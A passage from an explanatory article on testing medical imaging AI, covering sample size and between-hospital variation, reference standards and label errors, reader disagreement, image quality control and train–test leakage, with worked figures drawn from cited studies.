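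The right value of $\rho$ for an imaging model is usually unknown. Surveys of primary care often find small values, and *Social support systems as determinants of self-management and quality of life*, a study plan for patients with diabetes, assumed 0.03. Even with this small value, its 1,800 patients, in groups of 100, had an effective sample size of about 450. Treating the three makes of machine in the Swiss study as hospitals gives a $\rho$ of about 0.12 for sensitivity, but three groups are too few for a reliable estimate. Ignoring clustering makes confidence intervals too narrow, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains.

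### Predicting the next hospital

If a model's average sensitivity is 90% and $\rho$ is 0.05, its true sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}$, or 6.7 percentage points. A hospital thinking of buying the model wants to know the model's sensitivity there, which could be well below the average.

Random-effects pooling estimates both the average result across hospitals and how much hospitals truly differ. It treats each hospital's measured result as the sum of the average, that hospital's true difference from the average, and chance error. The true differences have standard deviation $\tau$. Each hospital's weight is $1/(\text{SE}_i^2 + \tau^2)$, where $\text{SE}_i$ is the standard error of its result. If $\tau$ is large compared with the standard errors, a very large hospital counts for little more than a medium-sized one, because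 each provides only one sample of the variation between hospitals.

The pooled average has a standard error, SE, which produces two different intervals:

$$\text{confidence interval for the average} = \text{average} \pm t \times \text{SE}$$

$$\text{prediction interval for a new hospital} = \text{average} \pm t' \times \sqrt{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

The multipliers $t$ and $t'$ are close to 1.96 when there are many hospitals and much larger when there are few. More hospitals shrink SE towards zero, but $\tau$ stays the same because it describes real differences. With 50 diseased patients from each hospital, a sensitivity of 90% and $\tau$ = 6.7 points, the margins are:

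| Hospitals | Margin for the average (points) | Margin for a new hospital (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 103 |
| 5 | 10 | 24 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 17 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 15 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 14 |

With three hospitals, the prediction interval is useless. Most of the improvement comes by about ten. At 20 hospitals, the average is known to within 4 points, but the next hospital's sensitivity could be as low as 75%. (The upper end would pass 100%, so in practice statisticians calculate on a different scale and convert back.)

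*External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from outside imaging: QRISK2, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke from medical records. Across 364 general practices, QRISK2's average AUC was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.826 to 0.833. The prediction interval for the AUC in a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88, about 17 times as wide.

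A model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg was tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. On average, it predicted 1.02 times the number of clots observed. But the prediction interval was 0.38 to 2.72, so in a new population it might predict little more than a third of the true number or nearly triple it.

Large imaging studies also find that AI performance varies. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) tested an AI system on 275,900 mammograms. Sensitivity ranged from 76.9% to 85.7% across sites and equipment, but only from 76.9% to 79.9% across three makes of scanner in the UK. The researchers attributed the wider range to regional differences. The Swiss study, which tested a different program, found a much larger gap between machines, so neither result can safely be applied to a third program.

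Prediction intervals are unreliable when hospitals are few and very different. *Random effects meta‐analysis* suggests calculating the interval for the average by several methods in that case. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, found this problem when they tested models that answer questions about X-rays on three collections from the US and Spain. They used two collections, plus up to 200 labelled answers from the third, to predict how often a model would agree with the third collection's labels. Intervals that should have contained the true count 95% of the time did so 87.0% of the time, and less often at the hardest institution. They conclude that each hospital has to measure agreement for itself.

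### Published guidance

For years, testers chose sample sizes by rules of thumb. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes from one large dataset. They recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, argue that such rules can give sample sizes that are too small or too large, because precision also depends on the setting and on how the model's scores are spread. They recommend calculating the sample size needed for each important measure and using the largest. Two of the measures concern calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual outcomes (for example, whether 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the outcome).

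Their worked example is a model that predicts which patients in hospital with COVID-19 will get worse, as 43% did:

| Measure | Target width of 95% interval | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Observed cases divided by predicted cases | 0.22 | 423 |
| Calibration slope (whether predicted risks are too extreme or not extreme enough) | 0.3 | 949 |
| AUC | 0.1 | 347 |

They add a fourth measure, net benefit, which weighs the benefit of correct flags against the harm of false ones. It needed fewer patients than the calibration slope, so the slope determines the required sample size of 949 patients, about 408 of whom get worse. The 100-case rule would have given 233 patients. In a simulation with 100 patients, a perfectly calibrated model could look badly wrong, with up to 30% of the patients it rated below 5% risk appearing to get worse.

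The AUC figure comes from a formula for its standard error, where $C$ is the expected AUC, $N$ the number of patients and $\phi$ the prevalence:

$$\text{SE}(C) = \sqrt{\frac{C(1-C)\left[1 + \left(\frac{N}{2}-1\right)\left(\frac{1-C}{2-C} + \frac{C}{1+C}\right)\right]}{N^2\,\phi(1-\phi)}}$$

With $C$ = 0.77, $\phi$ = 0.43 and $N$ = 347, the formula gives a standard error of 0.0255, so the 95% confidence interval has the target width of 0.1 (2 × 1.96 × 0.0255). Software finds $N$ by trying values until the interval is narrow enough, but *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) shows how to solve for $N$ directly.

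*Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) adds calculations for sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. It suggests confidence intervals no wider than 0.1, equivalent to the 5-point margin used above. In the COVID-19 example, these measures needed at most 933 patients at a 10% risk threshold, fewer than the calibration slope needed. These totals don't apply to screening, where 949 women would include about six cancers.

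Before paying for an existing dataset, testers can run the sample-size calculations in reverse to work out how wide the confidence intervals would be. If one dataset is too small, Riley and colleagues suggest combining data from several sources.

A sample size calculated in this way achieves its target width only on average. In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) instead let testers specify the chance, such as 90%, that the interval will be narrow enough. They also propose choosing the sample size by how much the study would improve the decision about whether to use the model. If a model is clearly better than treating everyone or treating no one, a small study is enough to show it, even if the estimate of its AUC is imprecise. In their case study, also on COVID-19, this approach needed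 considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely.

In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) simulated test sets of different sizes using the results of 19 models on each of 24 tasks. The number of cases needed for trustworthy intervals ranged from a few dozen to several thousand. For an interval 0.05 wide, outlining an organ or tumour required about 250 cases, and sorting images into categories required about 1,000 if every category counted equally. Sorting required more partly because the rarest category supplies few cases but affects the score as much as the others.

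Reporting rules now require researchers to justify their sample size, according to *powerROC* (2025), but researchers still use the old rules of thumb. *Colposcopic Imaging Carries Most of the Signal*, a September 2026 study of images of the cervix, cites the 100-case rule and tests on 140 patients, 26 of them in the smallest group. The researchers acknowledge that their results for each group are imprecise.

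### When the disease is too rare

If testers can find only ten cases of a rare disease and the model detects all ten, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity still extends down to 69%. If it detects 30 out of 30, the interval extends down to 88%. Testers can find more cases by searching the archives of many hospitals over many years, but the data will then include images from old scanners and reflect past ways of choosing patients. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* recommends setting a minimum number of rare but critical cases before the study starts, and prioritizing coverage of these cases when data are expensive.

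Enlarging a test set with altered versions of its existing images does not help, because twenty altered versions of one patient's slide are a cluster with a $\rho$ close to 1 and provide about as much information as the original slide. The pathology review suggests this method, called augmentation, for small datasets and mentions rare cancers in particular. It may be useful for training.

Showing that a model's sensitivity is above a minimum takes fewer cases than measuring it precisely. If a model finds 17 cases out of 17, the confidence interval excludes any sensitivity below 80%. But a model with a true sensitivity of 90% would find all 17 only about one time in six, so a good model would often fail this test. If testers can't collect even 17 cases, the manufacturer can exclude the disease from the system's intended use or tell buyers how few cases the test included.

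## How is the correct answer for each image established?

A sample-size calculation assumes that testers know which patients have the disease. The method they use to decide is called the reference standard. If it gives the wrong answer for some patients, a model is scored as wrong when it classifies them correctly and as right when it repeats the mistake. Adding more patients does not help, because the new labels contain the same kinds of error.

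### Five sources of labels

From strongest to weakest, the usual sources are these:

| Source | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy or surgery | An invasive procedure, which doctors do only for medical reasons | The needle misses the tumour; patients who looked healthy have no result |
| Clinical follow-up | Months or years of waiting, and access to later records | Disease that nobody diagnosed; disease that began after the scan |
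| Expert panel with adjudication | Several readings per image, plus discussion | Disease that the image doesn't show; mistakes that all the readers share |
| Single expert | One reading per image | Slips, and one person's view of where disease begins |
| Written report, searched by software | Almost nothing per image | Findings the radiologist left out; sentences the software misreads |

Follow-up mostly errs by missing disease. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (2024) assumes that a recorded diagnosis of bowel cancer is always correct but that the records miss some cancers. A single reader can also be wrong. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) cites error rates of 3–5% in radiologists' daily work and disagreement between readers of about 25% on some tasks.

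The strongest source is not always available. Doctors rarely take tissue from a suspected melanoma at the back of the eye, so studies of AI for that cancer rely on expert opinion or on whether the lesion grows. One study defined growth as more than 0.5 mm within 24 months. According to *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection and Risk Stratification of Choroidal Melanoma*, none of the studies reported a standard measure of how well the experts agreed. *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies*, a 2021 review of 186 studies on AI for cancer imaging, found that half used a definitive standard, such as tissue or follow-up, and that only five explained their choice.

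Labels for training can be cheaper than labels for testing. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues suggest having novices label the training images and reserving experts for the test set. They also advise measuring how much readers disagree on a small sample before labelling the rest, to find out how many readers the task needs.

### When only suspicious patients have a biopsy

Testers may include only patients with a biopsy result, because those labels are the most reliable. But doctors order biopsies for patients who look suspicious, and a model tends to flag the same patients. This distorts the model's measured accuracy, a problem called verification bias.

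Take 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer, and a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Doctors biopsied half of the patients whom the model flags and a tenth of those whom it clears:

| | Cancer, all patients | No cancer, all patients | Cancer, biopsied | No cancer, biopsied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 80 | 990 | 40 | 495 |
| Model clears | 20 | 8,910 | 2 | 891 |

Among the biopsied patients, the model's sensitivity is 40 out of 42, or 95%, and its specificity is 891 out of 1,386, or 64%. Testers who know the two biopsy rates can correct for the bias by counting each biopsied patient the model flagged twice and each one it cleared ten times. This works only if the biopsied patients are typical of all the patients the model flagged or cleared. Doctors are more likely to biopsy the cleared patients who look most worrying, so those patients probably have a higher rate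 of cancer than the cleared patients who weren't biopsied.

Studies commonly compromise by using a weaker standard for everyone else. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, a 2025 paper from Moscow, required tissue confirmation for malignant cases but only the agreement of two radiologists for benign ones. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* used tissue for biopsied lesions and two senior doctors' readings for the rest. If both the doctors and the model miss a cancer, the model's "no cancer" counts as correct. Later records reveal some of these missed cancers, as they did in the Swiss screening study. The Moscow radiologists could see biopsies from the 12 months after each mammogram.

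### When the test helps to set its own answers

Incorporation bias arises when the reference standard depends on the test it is supposed to check. The plainest case is counting the model's own output toward the reference standard. A 2025 commentary, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, criticises a study of commercial software for animal X-rays that defined the correct answer as the majority opinion of the radiologists and the software together.

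If two radiologists and the model set the correct answer by majority vote, the model is automatically counted as right whenever the radiologists disagree. When Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists check the labels of 120 X-rays from the Boston collection, one accepted the label and the other rejected it on 24 of them, a fifth of the sample. A model with the deciding vote could not have been marked wrong on any of those. Fixing the labels before anybody runs the model prevents this, and the breast ultrasound study did so for its tests of finding errors in reports.

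A milder form of this problem remains whenever readers label the same image that the model is given. If a small lung tumour doesn't show up on an X-ray, the panel labels the image "healthy", and a model that also misses the tumour is scored as correct. Such labels can measure how well a model agrees with experts, but not how well it detects disease. Measuring detection requires a label from another source, such as a CT scan of the same patient.

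### How label errors change a score

Let $p$ be the prevalence, $Se$ and $Sp$ the model's true sensitivity and specificity, and $Se_L$ and $Sp_L$ those of the labels. If the model and the labels make their mistakes independently, the formula for the sensitivity that testers will measure, given by Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, comes to

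$$\text{apparent sensitivity} = \frac{p\,Se_L\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp_L)(1-Sp)}{p\,Se_L + (1-p)(1-Sp_L)}$$

The denominator counts everybody whom the labels call ill, and the numerator counts those of them whom the model flags.

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. The model has a true sensitivity and specificity of 95%, and the labels have 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The labels are correct for 90 of the 100 ill patients and wrong for 18 of the 900 healthy ones, so 108 patients are labelled ill. The model flags 95% of the 90 (85.5) and 5% of the 18 (0.9), a total of 86.4 out of 108, so its sensitivity appears to be 80%. Its specificity appears to be 94%, close to the true 95%, because only 10 of the 892 patients labelled healthy are ill.

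The rarer the disease, the worse this gets. At 1% prevalence, the same labels contain about 20 false positives for every 9 true ones, and the model's sensitivity appears to be 33%. What matters is the labels' own positive predictive value, and the formula reduces to

$$\text{apparent sensitivity} = PPV_L \times Se + (1 - PPV_L)(1 - Sp)$$

In the first example 90 of the 108 positive labels are correct, so $PPV_L$ is 83%.

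Independence is a reasonable assumption when the model and the reference standard work by different mechanisms, as a scan and a biopsy do. It fails when readers labelled the same images, or when developers trained the model on labels from the same source as the test labels. For the 1,000 patients above, the results range between these extremes:

| Overlap between the model's errors and the labels' errors | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
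|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 78.7% | 93.8% |
| Independent | 80.0% | 94.0% |
| As much as possible | 100% | 96.4% |

The model's true sensitivity is 95% in every row. In the last row, it has learned to flag the 18 healthy patients who are wrongly labelled ill, and each flag counts as a correct detection. A model that reproduced the labels exactly would get a perfect score while missing a tenth of the ill patients.

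Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, calculated best and worst cases of this kind over a range of label quality. At 10% prevalence and with labels of 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the two cases for a model like this one were 37 percentage points apart. Even a perfect model appeared to have a sensitivity of only about 53% when the labels' specificity was 90%. (The paper's abstract attaches that figure to a specificity of 95%, for which the formula gives 69%.)

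Shared errors can distort measured accuracy outside imaging too. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the example of a test with 80% sensitivity, judged against a reference that detects half of all cases and has no false positives. The measured sensitivity is correct if the two tests' errors are independent, but it rises to 96% if the tests have a correlation of 0.4 among ill patients.

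If testers know how accurate the reference standard is, they can estimate a test's true accuracy from its apparent accuracy. In Sherwin's example of 110 patients, the test has an apparent sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 80%. If the reference has 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, the test's true figures are 91% and 86%. If the reference has 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity, Sherwin gives 85% and 100%, but his formula yields a specificity of 101.5%. That is impossible, so either the assumptions are wrong or chance has distorted a small sample. The correction is therefore only as reliable as the testers' knowledge of the reference's accuracy, and it still assumes that the test and the reference make errors independently.

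### Labels taken from written reports

Most of the large public chest X-ray collections take their labels from the cheapest source, radiologists' reports. Software searched the reports for the names of diseases and for phrases that rule them out.

Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, checked the labels of the NIH collection by looking at the X-rays himself, 50 for each label. He first counted a label as correct if the finding was at all plausible, and then applied a standard closer to clinical practice:

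| Label | Correct, lenient standard | Correct, clinical standard | Figure published by the dataset's creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Fluid around the lung | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | none |

The creators had tested their software on a different collection. Most of the "emphysema" images showed air trapped under the skin, a different condition with a similar name to the lung disease. These percentages are positive predictive values, so they can go directly into the short formula. Because 74% of the fluid labels were correct, a model with 95% sensitivity and specificity would appear to find 72% of cases if its errors were independent of the labeling errors. One radiologist did the whole audit, and he knew each image's label as he checked it, which may have made him more likely to agree with it.

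Oakden-Rayner argued that better software would not have solved the problem, because reports do not list everything in the image. A radiologist may write only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray, or leave out a finding that is irrelevant to the referring doctor's question. Two other studies from that period compared readings of the image with readings of its report. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), 24% of 1,000 chest X-rays had a normal report but an abnormal image reading, and 20% had the reverse.

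Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, made the same comparison on 500 X-rays from Stanford and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. Two readers who each mark 10% of images at random would agree on 82% of them, so if they actually agree on 91%, kappa is 0.5. Jain and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.31 to 0.43 between people reading the reports and people reading the images, depending on how uncertain reports were counted. In 101 cases the image readers saw an enlarged heart that the report reader had not marked, partly because intensive care reports often don't repeat a known finding. In 65 cases the report indicated fluid around the lung and the image readers saw none. Some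 of those reports described a small remnant that the radiologist could recognise from earlier X-rays, so the report may have been the better reference. Part of the disagreement arose because the instructions told report readers to mark only the most specific condition.

Rafferty and Rajan's audit suggests that the software is the source of error instead. Their two radiologists agreed with 49% to 59% of the labels on 240 images from Boston and Stanford. At least one of them rejected the label on 70 of the Stanford images, and the written report supported the radiologist in 64 of these. Each collection supplied 20 images for each of six labels, so these figures are not error rates for the whole collections. The software had also marked most of the sampled images as diseased, so false positives were easier to find than omissions. Together, the audits suggest that the software added diseases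 that the reports ruled out, and that the reports left out findings visible in the images.

Whether labels come from the image or the report can change which model performs best. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had radiologists label 650 X-rays from Cambridge and 735 from the Boston collection twice, once from the image alone and once from the report alone. For some diseases, the best model under one set of labels did badly under the other. They scored the models by AUC, so a difference in how many patients were labelled ill cannot by itself explain the change.

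### Labels written by language models

Large language models have made the software much better at reading reports. Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, used GPT-5.4 to label 24,434 chest CT reports from a public collection for 18 findings. On 100 reports that radiologists also labelled, these were the average agreements with the radiologists:

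| Labels | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The collection's original labels | 0.923 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.940 |
| Majority vote of three language models | 0.951 |

The original labels were good, and the differences measured on 100 reports are small enough to be uncertain. Radiologists also reviewed a sample of the cases in which GPT-5.4 and the original labels disagreed. Only one label fitted the report in 97 of these cases, and in 72 of them it was GPT-5.4's. The sample left out enlarged lymph nodes, the only finding on which the two sets of labels agreed poorly (kappa 0.309). In a separate review of disagreements about that finding, the radiologists sided with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99. Testing a model for enlarged nodes against the original labels would have given a largely meaningless score, even though the average kappa for the collection was above 0.9.

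The radiologists in this study judged the report text rather than the scans. If the original radiologist left out a finding, it is still missing from the label, however accurately the language model extracts the report's contents. The 2026 evidence therefore shows that extraction errors have become small, but the gap between report and image that Oakden-Rayner described remains.

Agreement between language models is weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement with people. *Med-AR* (2026) found strong agreement among the labels from seven language models, but warns that this agreement measures whether the extraction is reproducible and can miss errors the models share.

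Radiologists can also check AI-written labels against the image. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026), 17 chest radiologists checked labels that two language models had extracted from reports, with three radiologists reviewing each of 1,000 X-rays. For 619 X-rays, the majority did not fully accept the labels, though this count includes "agree mostly" responses, and the radiologists did not use that option consistently. The researchers kept only the 381 X-rays for which at least two radiologists fully agreed with the labels, and chose their 200 test cases from those.

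Wei and colleagues argue that the procedure saves time without lowering accuracy, since three experts check every case. But they did not compare it with radiologists labelling from scratch, so they can't rule out that the suggestions swayed the readers. The filter also removes images where the experts could not agree with the labels, and these images are likely to be among the hardest. A model may therefore score higher on the remaining 200 than it would on all 1,000, although the researchers partly offset this by favouring rare findings and patients with several findings.

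### When readers disagree

Readers disagree for different reasons, and the reason affects which way of combining their answers works best. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had two separate panels of three radiologists read the same 1,100 chest X-rays from India. They compared the two panels' answers using Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa:

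| Finding | One reader from each panel | Majority vote | Any reader on the panel | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Lung nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Counting any fracture that at least one reader reported worked best, because fractures are easy to miss but hard to dispute once someone points them out. For fluid in the lungs, readers used different thresholds for calling it present, and discussion helped. No method worked well for nodules, and Duggan and colleagues suggest that another type of scan may be necessary. Agreeing on definitions before reading starts can reduce disagreement over thresholds. *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* describes a session for that purpose, after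 which two readers independently labelled each image and the team settled the differences. Agreement between panels shows only that a method is repeatable, since two panels can miss the same nodule.

The way testers combine the readings also changes the model's score. Suppose three readers look at 1,000 images:

| Readers who see disease | Images | Model flags |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 57 |
| 2 | 20 | 14 |
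| 1 | 40 | 16 |
| 0 | 880 | 44 |

The same flags then produce these results:

| Reference standard | Images counted as diseased | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only unanimous images, the rest dropped | 60 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Majority vote | 80 | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Every reading kept, each counted equally | 86.7 | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Discussion, if it upholds half of the disputed images in each group | 90 | 80.0% | 93.5% |
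| Any reader | 120 | 72.5% | 95.0% |

Dropping disputed images gives the highest measured performance because it removes the difficult cases. The Moscow mammography study included only cases on which both radiologists agreed, so it could not measure how often they disagreed. Discussion tends to lower measured sensitivity compared with a majority vote, because it adds subtle positive cases that most readers missed at first. One of Duggan's panels reported 8% to 66% more positive cases after discussion for five of the six findings.

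When testers keep every reading, an image marked by one reader in three counts as one-third diseased. They can also compare the model with individual readers. In the example, an average reader marks 77% of the images that another reader marked, and the model flags 83%. Among images that another reader cleared, a reader marks 2% and the model flags 6.5%. Testers could not make either comparison with only a single combined label. The drawback of keeping every reading is that a careless reader counts as much as a careful one.

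Some images may have no correct yes-or-no answer. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) used 50 knee X-rays that were graded clearly healthy or clearly arthritic in the public collection they came from. A new panel of one radiologist and two trainees graded 23 of the 50 as doubtful.

The AI's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the public labels. On the 27 images that the panel considered clear, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. That second test is weak because 21 of the 27 knees had arthritis, so a student who answered "arthritis" every time would have scored 77.8%. The AI had learned from the public collection's labels, so students who copied its mistakes could be marked correct when those labels contained the same mistakes.

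The new panel's grades may not be more accurate than the public collection's. Before discussion, its members agreed poorly on the five-point arthritis scale (kappa 0.18), and their grades were more severe on average than those in the collection. Baltay and colleagues present the panel's grades as a competing reference. They analyzed the data with the doubtful knees left out, counted as healthy, and counted as arthritic, and the AI's benefit was not statistically significant in any of the three analyses.

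## What does quality control check, and can it go too far?

A correct label is no help if the image file beside it is damaged, shows the wrong body part or belongs to a patient the model has already seen. Quality control catches such problems before anybody runs the model. The usual checks start with single files and end with the whole collection:

| Check | What testers look for | Error in the evaluation if they skip it |
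|---|---|---|
| File integrity | Missing, damaged or half-downloaded files | The score covers only the patients whose files survived |
| Identifying information | Names, dates and numbers in the header or burnt into the picture | Besides the breach of privacy, a model can read the hospital or diagnosis off the text |
| Body part and view | Abdomens filed as chests, side views filed as frontal ones | Meaningless answers count as the model's mistakes |
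| Orientation | Rotated or mirrored images | Errors caused by the archive look like errors about the disease |
| Pixel inversion | Black and white swapped | One department's file format looks like a difference in its patients |
| Duplicates | The same picture stored more than once | The model sits a test whose answers it has seen, or one patient counts several times |
| Patient-level splitting | One patient's images in both training and test data | The score is too high |
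| Metadata consistency | Headers that contradict the image, or file properties that predict the label | Subgroup results are wrong, or the score reflects the file and not the disease |

### Checking single files

Files go missing more often than published results suggest. In *Label leakage through file headers*, Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) counted the files in their own copies of public mammography datasets. Their copy of CBIS-DDSM, a US collection of scanned film mammograms, had only 37 of the 284 views in one official test set, and their copy of VinDr-Mammo, from Vietnam, had 11,965 of 20,000 images. Without counting, a researcher could test a model on 13% of a test set and report the score as if it covered the whole set. Dataset builders can help by publishing checksums, which are short codes calculated from each file's contents that change if the file does.

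Removing identifying information involves both the file header and the picture. *A multimodal paired slit-lamp photography and anterior segment optical coherence tomography dataset* describes a collection of eye images prepared by removing text burnt into the pictures, stripping the metadata, and removing or blurring the dates. Each patient received a meaningless code, and the key stayed at the hospital.

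Quality control can remove too much information. According to *NephroNet*, every patient identifier and all the header data were removed from a kidney CT collection from hospitals in Dhaka before its release, and the scans were converted to ordinary image files. Users can't look up which slices show the same patient or which scanner made them, so any patient-level split relies on inferring which slices belong together.

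Headers are also a poor guide to what an image shows. In the 22,274 chest X-ray files examined for *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a header field meant to describe the series named the view in only 56.5%. In 2.9% of the files that did name it, the field would have placed a side view among the frontal ones. *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation* describes similar mistakes in MIMIC-CXR, along with 421 radiology reports that mentioned a different sex from other reports on the same patient. Some of these may be dictation errors, but others may be reports filed under the wrong person, in which case even a careful patient-level split can put the same patient in both the training and test sets.

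### An automated pipeline for chest X-rays

Checking 20,000 images by eye takes a radiologist weeks. The AIX-COVNET collaboration, a research group formed during the COVID-19 pandemic, built a free suite of programs called AutoQC to do much of the work. Its X-rays came from 39 centres in seven countries. The team developed the programs on British and Spanish data and tested them on three other datasets. After picking one image per patient and applying their inclusion rules, they had 21,862 X-rays. These are the main results:

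| Tool | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity conversion | Puts brightness and contrast on a common scale | Differences between manufacturers shrank |
| Text removal | Finds printed text and markers and fills in the gap from the surrounding picture | Removed all text from 88.5% of images; 8.9% had none; some or all remained on 2.7% |
| Cropping | Trims borders | Trimmed 57.2% of 7,556 images, none wrongly |
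| Quality score | Flags blurred, low-contrast or badly framed images | Sensitivity 34.0%, specificity 96.7% |

The suite also corrects inverted images and flags side views, misoriented images and pacemakers. *Enhancing Chest Radiograph Quality Control with Automation*, a trade summary, describes high sensitivity and specificity in detecting side views and misoriented images but gives no figures.

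The quality score missed two thirds of the poor images, mostly because it could not detect scratches and missing pixels, which were common in one of the test datasets. When the researchers excluded those images, it detected all the remaining poor ones. Its sensitivity at another hospital therefore depends on which faults that hospital's images have. One supervised radiologist in training labelled the images, so the study can't show how often experts would disagree about what counts as poor.

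Text removal works well, but in about one image in 200 the program also painted over part of the lungs because of jewellery or metal on clothing. In a test set, this could erase a sign of disease.

An experiment with the text tool shows why printed letters matter. Researchers trained some networks to recognise frontal X-rays using the original images and others using images without text. The networks trained on originals did significantly worse once the text was gone, so they had been relying on it. Those trained without text did well whether the researchers filled in the gaps or covered the text with black boxes. Testers can check a finished model the same way, by scoring it on a test set with and without the text. A large difference would be a sign that the model relies on the text.

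### Copies and shared patients

Leakage can happen without duplicate files, since slices of one patient's scan may be in both the training and test data. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) treats repeated images and shared patients as separate questions, because answering one doesn't answer the other.

Exact copies are easy to find by comparing pixels. Resized or compressed copies need a looser method such as perceptual hashing, which reduces each picture to a short code so that similar pictures get similar codes. This works badly on brain scans. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* explains that different slices share the same anatomy and dark background, so their codes match even when they are not copies, and testers have to compare the pixels of each suspected pair. Screening can also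 miss copies. The researchers in the duplicate study had not measured how many altered copies their two-stage screen would catch, and they suggest testing it on known alterations.

When each patient contributes many slices, randomly splitting the slices puts most patients in both the training and test sets. One widely reused brain tumour collection has 3,064 slices from 233 patients, about 13 each. If a developer randomly assigns a fifth of the slices to the test set, a test slice is free of leakage only if the patient's other 12 slices are all assigned there too. The chance of that is 0.2¹², or about four in a billion.

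*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) measured patient overlap between training and test data in two larger public collections that include slices from this one. In the first, the researchers could trace 201 of the 1,600 official test images to the original release, which has patient numbers. For 192 of those 201 (95.5%), the training data contained another slice from the same patient. In the second collection, the rate was 100%. The rate for the first collection's other 1,399 test images is unknown because they can't be traced to the original release.

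Collections like these spread when people download a public dataset, convert or split it, and re-upload it to a site such as Kaggle, often without the information needed to check it. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* used a pre-split copy of APTOS 2019, a collection of 3,662 retina photographs. The copy came without an explanation of how the images had been split, and the dataset has no patient identifiers. The researchers searched for near-duplicates across the split instead, but that search would miss one person's left and right eyes being in different parts of it. They also tested on a separate external dataset, which is the better safeguard.

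Mixing public datasets can leak patients even when each one is well split. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) compared public collections of digitised tissue slides used to train and test models that answer questions about pathology. One training set, WSI-Bench, contained most or all of the cases in four test sets:

| Test set | Share of its cases in the WSI-Bench training set |
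|---|---|
| WSI-VQA | 100% |
| SlideBench, questions | 92.3% |
| SlideBench, captions | 90.2% |
| WSI-Bench's own test set | 83.1% |

WSI-VQA separates patients correctly between its training and test sets, but training on WSI-Bench and then testing on WSI-VQA undoes that separation. Even within WSI-VQA, every test patient came from an institution that also supplied training patients, so the two sets share staining and scanning practices. This makes the dataset an internal test in the sense used for hospitals. Removing this overlap requires slides from institutions that are in none of the large public collections.

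Overlap between training and test images is harder to check for large pretrained models, whose developers often train on whatever images are public and seldom publish a full list. A hospital testing such a model on a famous public X-ray collection can't rule out that the model was trained on those images and their reports. The pathology audit could measure overlap only because both datasets in each comparison were public. When a model's training data is undisclosed, testers need images that nobody has released, such as those from the fifth of patients whose data MIDRC withholds, or images taken after the model's training ended.

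### When the file gives away the answer

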